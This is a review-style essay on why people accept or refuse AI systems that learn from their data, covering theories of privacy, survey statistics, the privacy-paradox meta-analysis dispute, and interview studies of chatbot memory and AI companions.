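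Cues can lead people to act against their own interests. In an online experiment, people admitted to more embarrassing or incriminating behaviour on a casual-looking site with the banner "How Bad R U" than on a formal one, although other respondents judged the formal site much safer. In other research, credible promises of confidentiality often made people less willing to answer sensitive questions, apparently because the promise brought the risk to mind. This seems to conflict with Culnan and Armstrong's finding that an assurance of fair practice removed the difference between worried and unworried customers. Perhaps a promise calms people who are already worried but alarms people who had not thought about the risk, in which case the same privacy notice could have opposite effects on different users.

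People also get used to being observed. Researchers in Helsinki installed monitoring equipment in homes, and the residents at first changed how they talked and dressed. Once someone had accidentally walked naked past a sensor, doing it again bothered them less. A household's ease with its thermostat after a year may therefore come more from getting used to it than from deciding that its benefits are worth the loss of privacy.

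Critics of this account can argue that there is little to explain. Herriger and colleagues summarise legal scholar Daniel Solove's argument that general attitudes to privacy and choices about particular risks are different things and need not match. Acquisti and colleagues answer with a study of social media users with specific worries. Among those most concerned about strangers finding out their sexual orientation, political views and partner's name, 48% publicly revealed their orientation, 47% their politics and 21% their partner's name.

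Turow and colleagues found that respondents who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to accept the supermarket's offer. This is a greater problem, at least for the claim that people disclose because they are ignorant. But general knowledge may influence people less than information they see when choosing. In an experiment with a shopping search engine, most participants ignored the sellers' privacy policies and bought at the lowest price. When the engine displayed differences in privacy protection next to the prices, a majority paid about 5% more to buy from the more protective sellers.

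That result also limits how far the idea of unstable preferences can be taken, since people used a clear comparison much as the calculus predicts. The gift card experiment should be read cautiously too, because only $2 was at stake. Research has also found that people value ordinary goods more once they own them, so the experiment may show that privacy is like other possessions.

### Feeling served and feeling used

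When a company copies someone's sleep times, that person still has everything they had before, yet people say that companies take their data. *Consumers and Artificial Intelligence*, a marketing paper by Puntoni, Reczek and colleagues (2021), comes closest to explaining why. It uses the term data capture for the experience of providing data to an AI system. People feel served when the system uses the data to save them effort or suit their tastes. They feel exploited when they sense that they have lost ownership of the data and lost personal control, which is the feeling that they, rather than other people or outside forces, determine what happens.

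How a company gets people's data is also part of why they accept or refuse these systems. Puntoni and colleagues distinguish data that people share, knowing who will use it and how, from data that they surrender without being sure. A third kind is the traces people leave in daily life, such as the map of a home that a robot vacuum cleaner makes as it works. Systems that learn habits depend heavily on these traces, which people don't consciously hand over.

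News stories illustrate the loss of control. A sex worker who had hidden her identity on Facebook was shocked when the site suggested her regular clients as people she might know. Another woman had put Amazon Echo speakers throughout her home. After one recorded a private conversation and sent it to someone in her address book, she swore never to plug it in again. In Germany, a man who asked Amazon for his own data received transcripts of a stranger's voice commands. A magazine's staff identified the stranger from the transcripts and described their own work as immoral and almost voyeuristic.

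The calculus can explain Danielle's reaction, since she said she could no longer trust the device and so her estimate of the risk had gone up. It can also explain the reaction of the sex worker, who faced a grave danger. The magazine staff's outrage is harder to explain because they had lost nothing, and the calculus counts only the decision-maker's own gains and losses.

Puntoni and colleagues also expect people to do more than refuse. They draw on reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that someone has restricted, which can make people hostile to whoever restricted it. Users might disable sensors, invent profiles or wear clothing that confuses facial recognition. Some of this could also come from carefully weighing benefits and risks, since a false profile may be an easy way to keep a service and avoid its risks. Sabotage that takes effort and gains the user nothing would be better evidence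 for reactance.

This account applies more easily than contextual integrity to what a recipient does with data it already holds. ChatGPT's Singapore itinerary and Muse's late-night nudges both rely on inferred preferences. The itinerary leaves the decision to the traveller, whereas the nudges use what the system has learned to influence the user's decision. A user could reasonably feel served by the itinerary and used by the nudges, even if no data left either company.

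The main problem is that Puntoni and colleagues illustrate their framework with anecdotes but don't test it. They leave open when service turns into exploitation. They ask future research to examine, among other questions, whether familiarity dulls the feeling of being exploited, whether people overlook it when they badly want what the system provides, and whether a device that always listens might come to seem less invasive than one that listens only when activated. Until these questions are answered, almost any reaction to a new product would fit the framework. They are firmer about control, but warn that asking for consent at every step could overload people and leave them feeling less in control.

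### Where the predictions differ

Raising the benefit of an offer, adding a new recipient or giving people more control should help to separate these accounts. A single refusal is weak evidence for any one of them. Respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) rejected exchanging emails, search histories and access to their devices for premium, personalised AI features, and would not give an AI agent unrestricted access for $200 in value. People who think this flow of information is improper would refuse, but so would people who put the expected harm at $300. Researchers would need to raise the offer in steps and ask at each one whether the exchange seems acceptable and whether the person would take it.

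Control is just as hard to interpret when people doubt that it works. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a study of AI chatbots, 121 participants (34.2%) doubted that privacy controls would work as promised. Forty of them also wanted to disclose more honestly if they had the controls. The doubts fit resignation, while the wish to disclose more fits an experiment that Acquisti and colleagues describe, in which people with more control over the publication of their information shared more sensitive details with a wider audience. The table includes the calculus for comparison.

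| Account | The benefit rises | The recipient changes | The company offers control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy calculus | More people accept | Acceptance changes only if people's expected harm or dislike of observation changes | More people accept if they think the control reduces harm |
| Contextual integrity | Some may take the offer, but they still think an improper flow wrong | Objections grow if the new recipient does not belong to the setting, even at equal risk | Little changes, because consent alone does not make a flow proper |
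| Resignation | More may take the offer, but few come to think it fair | Little changes, because people expect the data to spread anyway | More people refuse if refusal clearly works, and little changes if it does not |
| Limited knowledge | More people accept if the benefit is immediate and easy to see | Little changes unless people notice the new recipient | People disclose more, even if the protection is no better |
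| Served or exploited | More people accept, unless the better service shows them how much the company knows | Fewer people accept if the data moves without their say | More people accept, unless the choices overwhelm them |

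## What surveys find

Researchers have tested these explanations mostly by asking people questions. Pollsters question a sample chosen to resemble a whole population, which makes polls better at showing how common each view is. Academic researchers more often give a long questionnaire to a smaller group and look for answers that go together, such as trust in a company and willingness to share data with it.

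### Worried users and uninterested non-users

Most Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure. In a February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults how the increased use of AI would affect the security of their personal information. Of the respondents, 71% said it would become less secure, 3% said more secure, 10% expected little difference, and 16% were not sure.

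In the same survey, 49% of adults said they used AI chatbots. Only 29% gave any answer other than "less secure", so even if all of them used chatbots, at least 20% of adults must both use chatbots and expect AI to make their data less secure. That is at least two in five chatbot users.

These users' answers may be consistent, because Pew asked about AI use in general. Someone who expects criminals to use AI to break into bank records could not prevent that by giving up a chatbot. The privacy calculus concerns particular disclosures, such as telling a chatbot about a rash, and many people make them. Among chatbot users, 42% said they used chatbots for medical advice, and 20% for emotional support or advice.

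Pew also gave the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots a list of possible reasons for not using them. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%. Concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason for 54% and a minor reason for another 24%. Distrust of the answers was a major reason for 45%, and not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason for 29%.

People could choose several reasons, so these figures don't show which one was decisive. Since 60% and 54% add up to more than 100%, at least 14% of non-users must have called both lack of interest and privacy major reasons. Someone who expects almost no benefit will refuse even a small risk, and might not use even a perfectly private chatbot. Pew also supplied the reasons, and it is easier to agree with a listed worry than to think of it unprompted.

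Changes over time suggest that rising trust does not explain the growth in chatbot use. In the summer of 2024, 33% of adults said they had ever used a chatbot. In 2026, 49% said they currently used one, which is a stricter measure. Yet the share with little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in both years. The new users may have been people who already trusted the companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm them personally, although younger adults use chatbots more.

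In the survey, 11% of all adults said they had a learning thermostat, and 18% said they had a doorbell that uses AI, for instance to recognise a person at the door. Ownership is a poor measure of acceptance, because a tenant may have a learning thermostat that the landlord installed, and a homeowner without one may just have an old thermostat that still works.

DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports on what people tell chatbots, based on a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults. DuckDuckGo markets its search engine, browser and AI chat as private, so it has a commercial interest in showing that other chatbots are risky. Of the AI users surveyed, 32% said they had told an AI something they had kept from people such as a close friend, a parent or a doctor. Among those who called themselves AI enthusiasts, 56% said this.

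DuckDuckGo found that 53% of respondents did not know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on users' conversations by default, and only 25% realised that courts or the police can demand them. It also found that 58% were uncomfortable with AI companies using their conversations for training, and it concludes that people like these practices less as they learn more about them. The 58% alone does not support that conclusion, because it measures discomfort at one moment. To show that knowledge changes people's views, researchers would have to compare informed and uninformed people, or question the same people before and after telling them.

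### Liking the service, disliking the collection

Pew does not ask people which services they would accept in exchange for which data. A survey in autumn 2019 covered this, with 1,065 respondents in Germany, 1,092 in Great Britain and 1,059 in the United States. The results are dated, since they predate ChatGPT by three years, but they show a pattern that any account of acceptance has to explain.

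Large majorities in Germany, Britain and the United States accepted personalised recommendations for shopping, films and music. Personalised political advertising was unacceptable to 61% of Germans, 61% of Britons and 51% of Americans. Most people in each country also objected to companies recording whom they communicate with, where they go, and what they search for. Depending on the country, 64% to 75% of respondents rated personalised services as more acceptable on average than both the personal information and the recorded data those services use. The researchers called this difference the acceptability gap.

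An average like this depends on which services and types of data the survey lists. A film service doesn't need a customer's emails, so a list of data that includes emails would produce a gap even among people with consistent views. A fairer comparison pairs each service with the data it most obviously needs.

| Share who found it acceptable | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
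| Recommending films and music | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Recording which videos people watch | 44% | 52% | 62% |
| Recommending products | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Recording what people buy | 44% | 47% | 51% |

The gap remains, at between 26 and 38 percentage points. The researchers' question about services asked how acceptable it was for websites to collect and use data about people and their past activities to personalise something. Respondents who accepted film recommendations had therefore just read that the recommendations depended on data about them. This counts against one explanation the researchers considered, that people do not realise a service needs the data.

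The wording of the questions may also explain the difference. The question about services named a benefit but described the data vaguely, while the question about data named each kind of data but no benefit. People who weigh benefits against risks should be more favourable when they can see the benefit. Contextual integrity explains the difference equally well, because "web services and applications" might do anything with a viewing history, while a recommendation is a particular use that fits the reason for watching. The survey cannot separate these explanations because no question named both the data and the purpose precisely.

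General concern about privacy did not explain the differences between countries. About 82% of people in each country said they were somewhat or very concerned about their data privacy, yet Americans accepted more kinds of data collection than Germans did. Perhaps the two groups were used to different things. Within each country, more concerned respondents were more likely to have changed their privacy settings or used protective tools.

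### Measuring a worry

To test the privacy calculus, researchers need a finer measure of concern than one question with four possible answers. The best-known is the Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns (IUIPC) scale, which Naresh Malhotra and colleagues published in 2004. It divides concern into three parts: collection (how much data companies gather), control (how much say people have over it), and awareness (whether people know how companies use it). Respondents rate their agreement with statements about each part, and the researcher combines the ratings into a score.

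Other researchers have built rival scales. Hong and Thong's *Internet Privacy Concerns* tried to resolve inconsistencies among earlier scales, which divided privacy concern into different parts, related those parts in different ways and worded their statements differently. Two studies can therefore both report an effect of "privacy concern" after asking noticeably different questions.

Researchers also adapt the statements to the technology they are studying. In *Disclosure Intention in Generative AI*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2025) based five statements on the 2004 scale, covering worries that generative AI might collect information without permission, leak it, or use it for purposes the user doesn't understand. The answers were consistent, with a reliability of 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This shows that the statements measure the same thing, but what they measure may be closer to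 perceived risk than to general concern, because every statement is about one kind of recipient.

Earlier studies found correlations of .62 and .73 between general concern and perceived risk, so the two are closely but not perfectly related. Correlations range from −1, where one score always falls as the other rises, to 1, where both always rise together. At 0, a straight line doesn't help predict one score from the other.

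### The dispute over the paradox

Yu and colleagues (2020) statistically combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis. They reported that privacy concern had no significant effect on what people disclosed, and concluded that the privacy paradox exists. Dienlin and Sun replied that the analysis could not support this conclusion, and their objections also apply to much other research on the subject.

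Yu and colleagues hypothesized that there would be no effect, then treated a non-significant result as confirmation. The basic objection is that too few participants or a poor measure can hide a real effect, so failing to find one does not show that there is none.

They had also tested only part of the effect. In their model, concern could influence disclosure by changing what people intended to do, and perhaps in other ways. They based their conclusion only on the other ways, leaving out the effect through intentions. The plain correlation between concern and disclosure in their data was −.063, small but statistically significant. Perceived risk had a larger negative relation to disclosure, at −.165, and Dienlin and Sun argue that any test of the paradox should include it.

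Yu and colleagues also made errors in their calculations. They compared a model without a direct link from concern to disclosure with one that included it, and reported that the larger model fitted the data far worse. That is impossible, because the larger model had every possible link and so had to reproduce the data exactly. On their measure of misfit, where 0 is perfect, they reported .368 for the larger model and .008 for the smaller. When Dienlin and Sun repeated the analysis, they got 0 for the larger model and .08 for the smaller.

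Dienlin and Sun then set .05 in either direction as the smallest correlation that matters. The likely range in Yu and colleagues' data, about −.12 to −.01, includes values on both sides of −.05, so on this test the data neither establish the paradox nor rule it out. A 2017 meta-analysis of 166 studies had found a correlation of −.13 between concern and sharing information, with a likely range of −.18 to −.07. Every value in that range is large enough to matter, which counts against the paradox. In a separate calculation, Yu and colleagues' data were about four times as probable if the true correlation is small and negative than if it is zero.

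Dienlin and Sun acknowledge that they could not check the underlying data, because Yu and colleagues did not report the results of the individual studies. Dienlin also discloses that most of his earlier studies found evidence against the privacy paradox. Their criticism of the inference is still sound, because it does not depend on who is right about privacy.

The remaining relationship is weak. If concern and disclosure scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −.13 means that 46% of people with above-average concern disclose more than average, compared with 54% of people with below-average concern. At −.063, the shares are 48% and 52%. Using a concern score to predict whether a particular person would connect an email account to an assistant would be little better than guessing.

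The dispute also leaves open one version of the paradox, that worried people give away a great deal. This can be true even if concern and disclosure are negatively correlated, which refutes only the claim that concern makes no difference. Suppose everyone in a town scores 4 or 5 out of 5 for concern, and the people who score 4 tell a chatbot ten private facts a week while those who score 5 tell it eight. Concern and disclosure are then strongly and negatively related, yet everyone is worried and still discloses at least eight private facts a week.

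*Understanding Information Privacy Concerns* (Luu and Harrison, 2026), a newer meta-analysis, combined 305 papers from three decades. It covered 24 possible causes of concern, 7 possible consequences, and 6 factors that researchers had treated as both. Assurances from companies, a sense of control, the sensitivity of the information and a feeling of vulnerability had stronger effects on concern than age, gender or personality. This agrees with Culnan and Armstrong's finding about promises of fair procedures.

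The survey method may partly explain that ranking. A sense of control is an opinion, and people who are annoyed with a company may let the annoyance affect every opinion they give about it. Annoyance cannot strengthen the relation between age and concern in the same way, because age is not an opinion. This explanation is weaker for personality, which had less effect even though researchers usually measure it by asking people about themselves.

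Luu and Harrison also report that concerned users of AI systems often keep sharing information, even though concern usually reduces sharing. These users may find AI useful enough to outweigh the worry, or they may be resigned to sharing. The finding could also come from sampling only users, which leaves out anyone whose concern led them to quit a service or never start using it.

### Studies of AI services

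Much of the recent work on AI uses path models, which are diagrams of arrows between questionnaire scores, with a number on each arrow. Suppose two people differ by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, on the score where an arrow starts, and match on the other scores that point to the same place. The number is how many standard deviations apart we should expect them to be on the score where the arrow ends.

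*When AI Conversations Become Advertising Data* (2026) applied such a model to advertising based on chatbot conversations. Researchers asked 435 people in Jordan who shop through social media to imagine asking an AI assistant on a social media site for help choosing a product, and telling it their preferences and budget. The respondents also imagined later seeing an advert on the same site for a similar product. They then rated how personalised the advert seemed, how useful that was, how much it worried them, how far they trusted the platform's algorithms, and how likely they would be to buy.

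| From | To | Number on the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the advert as personalised | Finding the personalisation valuable | 0.484 |
| Seeing the advert as personalised | Privacy concern | 0.200 |
| Finding the personalisation valuable | Trust in the algorithms | 0.370 |
| Privacy concern | Trust in the algorithms | −0.330 |
| Trust in the algorithms | Intention to buy | 0.573 |

Multiplying the numbers along a route gives the effect of the whole route. Personalisation raises trust by 0.484 × 0.370, or 0.179, because people find it valuable, and lowers trust by 0.200 × 0.330, or 0.066, because it worries them. The net gain in trust is 0.113. Multiplying this by 0.573 gives a gain in buying intention of about 0.06 standard deviations. The routes work as the privacy calculus predicts, but their combined effect on buying intention is very small.

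The researchers chose the directions of the arrows from theory, so the arrows don't establish what caused what. Everyone read the same story, so any difference in how personalised the advert seemed came from the readers. Readers who already trusted the platform might have found the advert more valuable because of that trust, which would reverse one of the arrows.

People who thought the platform explained its use of data clearly were no less worried by personalisation than others, although among them value led more strongly to trust. This does not show that privacy notices fail to reassure people, because the researchers did not vary the notice and the story did not describe one. Respondents were rating an impression of clarity rather than reacting to an explanation.

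Qiu and colleagues asked 302 people, most of them young, what they would share with generative AI. Trust had the strongest relation to their intention to disclose (0.306), followed by privacy concern (−0.242) and expected benefits from personalisation (0.182). Together the three accounted for about 29% of the variation in intention. Niu also found that trust raised people's intention to disclose on generative AI platforms and that privacy concern lowered it.

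The plain correlation between concern and intention in Qiu and colleagues' data was −.42, several times the figures in the meta-analyses. People's concerns may matter more with generative AI, but the survey questions could also explain much of the difference. One statement about trust was about the security of the system's data processing, and one about concern was about the security of disclosing information to it, so a person who answered one had nearly answered the other. A statement about benefits was about whether they justified disclosure, which is close to asking for the result of the calculus. Also, 24% of the respondents had never used generative AI, so they were predicting how they would behave with an unfamiliar product.

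*Gradual Privacy Paradox in AI Fitness* (2026) reports a survey of 596 Chinese and Korean adults, 537 of them in mainland China, about fitness services that use AI to monitor activity and give advice. The researchers put each person's privacy concern and willingness to accept risk on a common scale, then subtracted the second from the first. Under the simplest version of the calculus, people whose concern exceeded their willingness to accept risk should have been less willing to use the services, but the results did not fit this prediction well.

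People who worried more were slightly more willing. In the published model, someone with average views on everything else has a 58% chance of being in the more willing group if their worry index is one standard deviation below average, and a 69% chance if it is one standard deviation above. How clearly a service was explained and how safe it seemed mattered more. One extra point on the five-point scale for clarity and safety raises an average respondent's chance from 64% to about 79%.

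The researchers interpret this as satisficing, or settling for what is good enough rather than looking for the best. On this view, people tolerate some worry as long as the service is useful and basic protections seem adequate. Other interpretations fit equally well. The respondents were mostly experienced users of fitness apps, and frequent users have more reason to think about their data. Subtracting one score from the other also makes it impossible to tell which one produced the result. The response surface analysis by Kezer and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the two scores separate.

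The model also controlled for people's willingness to trade data for convenience. That attitude is so close to accepting risk that controlling for it makes it hard to say how worry still differs from acceptance. The result is therefore better evidence that worried people use these services than that worry makes them keener to use them.

All these studies measured what people thought or intended. *Research on Intention versus Actual disclosure through dual process of privacy decision-making*, a master's thesis by Ravomanana Lan Yon Sue (2022), compared intended with actual disclosure to AI assistants in a survey of 109 people. Like the app experiment by Kobsa and colleagues, the thesis separates careful weighing from reliance on cues. The cues were how long someone had used the assistant and what they had been told about privacy protection.

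Benefits and concern predicted what people intended to disclose better than what they actually disclosed, while the cues influenced actual disclosure. If that is right, studies of intentions overstate how well the privacy calculus explains disclosure, because a questionnaire gives people time to weigh things they would not weigh in the middle of a task. The sample of 109 people is too small to settle the matter. At that size, an observed correlation of .20 is compatible with a true value from about .01 to .37, so it is hard to tell whether one influence is stronger than another.

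### One questionnaire, one moment

When all the answers come from one questionnaire, something that affects two of them can make them correlate even if neither affects the other. Suppose liking AI has a correlation of .6 with both trust in a chatbot and the intention to share data, and trust has no effect on sharing. Trust and intention will still have a correlation of .6 × .6, or .36, not far below the .43 that Qiu and colleagues found.

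The researchers in Jordan tried to rule out such effects by including a question unrelated to their theory, about people's taste in interface design. If some people gave high ratings to everything, answers to that question would have been correlated with answers to the others. Adjusting for it changed almost nothing, so a general habit of giving high ratings probably does not explain their results. But this check could miss the effect of a person's liking for AI, which need not affect their taste in interfaces.

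A single questionnaire also can't show whether trust or sharing came first, because the answers would look the same either way. Trust may lead people to share, but people who have shared a lot with an assistant without any trouble may come to trust it. Someone who has already told a chatbot about a divorce might also prefer to believe that the company is careful.

Another problem is that these studies compare different people, while the privacy calculus is about how one person decides. A pattern found across people can be the reverse of the pattern within each person. In the made-up example below, three people use the same fitness app and rate their worry from 1 to 5, first in an ordinary month and again after news of a data breach.

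| Person | Worry in an ordinary month | Facts shared | Worry after the breach | Facts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Ben | 3 | 14 | 4 | 12 |
| Carla | 4 | 18 | 5 | 16 |

In either month, a survey would find that the most worried person shares the most. Carla uses the app every day, so she shares more and has had more reason to think about where the data goes. But all three share less when their own worry rises, as the calculus predicts. The positive relationship in the Chinese and Korean fitness survey could have arisen this way. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people more than once, because a survey taken in one month doesn't measure how each person changes.

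## The reasons people give in interviews

In an interview, people explain a choice in their own words and the interviewer can ask what they meant, whereas a questionnaire offers only the answers its designers thought of. Interviews are therefore good for discovering reasons that nobody had listed and for finding mistaken beliefs about what a system does, but they are poor at showing how common a reason is. In each of the chatbot studies described here, researchers interviewed between 14 and 40 people, all of whom already used chatbots or AI companions, so the studies leave out people who refuse such products altogether.

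The interviewees gave seven main types of reason. Usefulness, a relationship with the AI, trust in the company, having nothing to hide, and resignation make people more willing to let a system remember them. Loss of control and fear that the system will profile them inaccurately make them less willing.

### Usefulness and closeness

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27 by video call, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. Participants most often said memory would save effort and make the answers fit them better. One student liked not having to re-enter everything while working on a large assignment. Another participant expected ChatGPT to pick up on unstated needs. Some of this was hope rather than experience, since one participant had never used the memory feature and another did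 not know whether it existed.

People can want an AI system to remember their work without wanting it to learn about them. In *Biased or Personalized?* (Entezami and Endres, 2026), 20 people from a large public university spent up to an hour building a personal website with their own ChatGPT accounts. In interviews afterward, one participant was pleased that ChatGPT already had his background information and had filled it in. Others wanted it to remember a project's code but nothing about them, and one of them said, "I want it to feel like a machine."

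Entezami and Endres conclude that people prefer memory limited to a project, but only some of the participants distinguished it from memory shared across conversations. One was happy for the company to keep collecting her information as long as it personalised the results. Those who made the distinction did not mind ChatGPT knowing a fact, but they minded the fact turning up in an unrelated conversation, much as contextual integrity predicts.

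AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character, attract people for other reasons. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of companions and similar characters, eight of them about memory. One was delighted when a companion asked whether her last batch of jasmine had dried yet. Another described a character who silently put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a gesture from an earlier scene. These users saw being remembered as a sign of care, and they liked it best when the companion did not announce that it remembered.

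Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 people aged 18 to 44 in early 2025, most of them users of the companion app Replika. Several worried more about the platform losing their data than about it collecting too much. One said she feared losing her conversations because she enjoyed them so much. The standard scale of privacy concern, whose questions cover collection, control and awareness, does not measure this worry. Automatically deleting old chats would reassure many privacy-minded users but alarm users who fear losing their data.

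Ma, He and colleagues (*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, 2026) interviewed 17 people in Asia, Europe and North America with current or former AI partners. Thirteen disclosed more as the relationship developed, including sexual experiences, traumatic memories and their finances. Some did so because the AI partner had confided in them first. Many kept their whole chat history even after a breakup, whereas people leaving a human partner often delete things. Ma and colleagues think they kept it because they did not believe an AI could betray them. One participant felt guilty about having posted intimate details of the relationship online without the AI partner's consent, then deleted the posts and confessed, which is hard to describe as estimating benefit and risk.

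### Trust, nothing to hide and resignation

Several of Chiu and Foote's participants trusted the companion but distrusted the company that made it. One thought Replika was safer than a friend because there was no risk of "someone like her telling somebody". Another said he worried more about the company behind the technology than about the technology itself. But the company gets the data through the companion, so someone who tells the companion a secret because it cannot gossip has overlooked the risk from the company.

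Some people also trust the company, often on slight evidence. One man with an AI partner on the app Nomi trusted its maker because the company was small, he had sometimes talked to its chief executive, and the staff insisted that they encrypted the chats. Some of Chiu and Foote's participants also felt more comfortable with small companies at first, but then wondered whether a small company could afford good security. People can thus take a company's small size as a sign of good intentions but also of less competence. In both cases they are judging the chance of harm, so this kind of trust fits the privacy calculus even when the evidence is poor.

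Trust plays a similar part in homes. *SoK* (2025), a review of privacy protections for smart homes, describes earlier research in which some people believed that the companies collecting their data protected it carefully. In other research, people who trusted data collectors less wanted more control over their data. A household that trusts a thermostat's maker may never look for the controls, and so never learn whether its trust is justified.

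Five of the 17 people with AI partners worried little about privacy in practice. One said he had "nothing to hide", another called her data "one drop of water in the sea", and a third called the data "not valuable". Someone with nothing to hide expects little harm from exposure, while someone who sees their data as a drop in the sea expects that nobody will look at it. The participant who called the data "not valuable" also said it would be shameful if the sexual conversations became public. These two statements are consistent if the participant thought exposure would be very harmful but very unlikely.

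Some people say they are too uninteresting for anyone to watch, or that they have nothing to hide. Both claims are weaker against a system that learns habits than against a human snoop. A snoop has to choose whose messages to read, but software can build a profile of everyone. People who say they have nothing to hide are usually thinking of what they have said, but the system may also have inferred things they never said.

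Resignation is easy to confuse with this lack of worry. One man with an AI partner worried about some things but accepted disclosure as unavoidable because so much about him was already public. This is resignation in Draper and Turow's sense. Chiu and Foote also describe as resigned a participant who said, "I don't really care too much," and thought the data would not matter in the long run, but that sounds closer to having nothing to hide. A reliable way to refuse should matter to the man with the AI partner but not to the indifferent participant.

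*Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study of people who use AI assistants, suggests that the problem is often the lack of a way to control what the assistant keeps. Its participants lacked confidence that they could control this more than they lacked concern about it. Even those who wanted to set limits could not, because the assistants gave them no useful way to do so.

### Losing control and being wrongly described

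Many worries are about particular consequences. Zhang and colleagues' participants feared leaks of unpublished research, source code and bank statements. One expected a profile of his habits to lead to scams and advertising calls. Another worried that someone could combine harmless details, such as a school and a student number, to work out who he was.

Among the 17 people with AI partners, 11 worried that others might see their conversations, especially family, friends or colleagues. Seven worried about monitoring by the platform, and six about what the AI partner might remember or find out by itself. These counts show little beyond which worries came up most in this group. Even in a random sample of 17 people with AI partners, a count of 11 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 38% to 86%. Ma and colleagues instead recruited through online communities and direct messages,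 and several people declined after asking their AI partner whether to take part.

In the terms of the privacy calculus, some people dislike being observed, whatever the expected harm. One participant said the setting that stopped a company from training on her chats was "hidden away in a corner" and felt deceived, though she described no harm from the training. Another was content for an AI to recall what he had told it, but would find it creepy if it looked up where he lived without being asked. A participant in Zhang and colleagues' study compared a system drawing conclusions about you to "running naked".

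For *AI Never Forgets* (2026), Chen, Molina and colleagues interviewed 20 ChatGPT users of varied backgrounds. The users described its memory as unemotional and more detailed and accurate than a human's, and said it did not forget. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them. They may have expected it to forget passing remarks, as people do, in which case even an accurate note of one would be unwelcome.

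An AI system can also form a wrong impression of a user from accurate notes. The clearest examples come from Guo and colleagues' interviews. One companion asked a user "are you okay?" while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been low two days earlier. Another kept warning a user against cold drinks after the user had asked for something iced. A third treated its user as introverted in every situation, although she was sometimes outgoing. A user who had told a companion about a bad mood thought a week was long enough for it to remember the mood, if it had to remember it at all.

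Entezami and Endres had their 20 participants read their own saved memories in private. The 14 who had any generally found them accurate, but several noticed outded entries or notes from one-off conversations that meant little to them. The choice of what to save can also give a distorted picture of a user. In Zaman and Hoque's audit, sensitive health disclosures appeared in 21% of conversation logs but 41% of memory entries, so someone reading only the memories would think these users were less healthy than their chats suggested.

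Accurate notes can also hurt users. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026), which draws on forum threads rather than interviews, describes a user who discovered that a companion had saved notes about their social anxiety and felt judged rather than helped.

These users need ways to correct entries, let them expire, or keep them out of the wrong conversation, though people differ over which. One of Guo and colleagues' participants wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, and another wanted to mark entries as outdated. Nobody argued against being asked, but the interviewers did not establish that everyone would want to be asked every time.

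### Mistaken beliefs

Interviews are most useful for showing what people believe they have agreed to. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants thought memory lasted only for one conversation. Others thought the company trained the underlying model on their chats, so other users might see what they had written. A third group thought the system summarised conversations and stored selected points separately, which is close to how ChatGPT's saved memories worked. Many said they did not know how memory worked.

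Someone who thinks the memory ends with the chat may confide too much, while someone who thinks all memories go into a shared model may refuse a feature over a risk it does not pose. Some of these apparently mistaken beliefs may have been true of other products, because the participants also used chatbots such as Kimi, and the researchers acknowledge that people mixed up several kinds of memory.

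Many people had not thought about the subject. For *Ghost of the past* (2024), Zhang, Ye and colleagues interviewed 40 Chinese users with an average age of 22.6. Only five understood that a chatbot could remember things over the long term, and 35 had never opened the page for managing memories. Of the five who had, three deleted everything, two kept everything, and none went through the entries one by one.

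The interviewers then explained how memory worked, and all 40 participants wanted more control over it. Thirty-five gave privacy as a reason for managing memories and 14 gave accuracy. Participants formed these reasons during the interview, in response to the explanation, so the reasons cannot explain what they had done before. Most had been living with memory without having decided to, and a typical comment was "I never considered GPT has this function before this day."

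### How people protect themselves

The most common tactic is to withhold some kinds of information. Zhang and colleagues' participants were willing to let ChatGPT remember coding formats, writing habits and textbook material, but held back bank card and identity numbers, unpublished papers, political views and home addresses. One erased identifying details from a text before entering it.

Users of AI companions try harder to hide their identities than to limit what they say. Four of Chiu and Foote's participants used fake names, one used a separate email address, and four withheld photos. One participant thought text was safe to share because nobody could trace it back to her, whereas a company could trace a face. Nine of the 17 people with AI partners tried to protect their own or other people's identities, often by playing a character, though details of their real lives slipped in as their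 trust grew. One ran an AI partner locally, and another sometimes chatted in Russian, expecting the platform to have trouble reading it.

Interviewees often protected other people more carefully than themselves, masking friends' faces in photos and replacing colleagues' names with false ones. The usual privacy calculus leaves out this concern for others.

These tactics protect people from only some dangers. A false name makes a leaked chat harder to connect to a person, but one woman who had deleted her account with a companion app kept getting promotional texts because the company still had her phone number. A system can still infer a topic that a user leaves out, as Alice's email about sick leave showed. One participant told Chiu and Foote that users control little beyond what they say to a companion. Zaman and Hoque's audit found that ChatGPT had saved nearly all the entries without being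 asked, which supports his point.

Deletion is even less reliable. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants doubted that deleting a memory on screen removed it from the company's database. A Nomi user found that he could delete his chat history only by deleting the character. Garimella points out in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete the memory made from it. Zaman and Hoque add that by September 2026 ChatGPT had begun to show a summary of what it remembered, with the individual entries hidden by default. That makes it harder for users to find an entry they want to remove.

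One of Guo and colleagues' participants started a new chat to keep a personal problem away from a new task, but the chatbot had memory across conversations and brought the problem up again. Before chatbots had this memory, starting a new chat was a simple way out of a conversation that had gone wrong.

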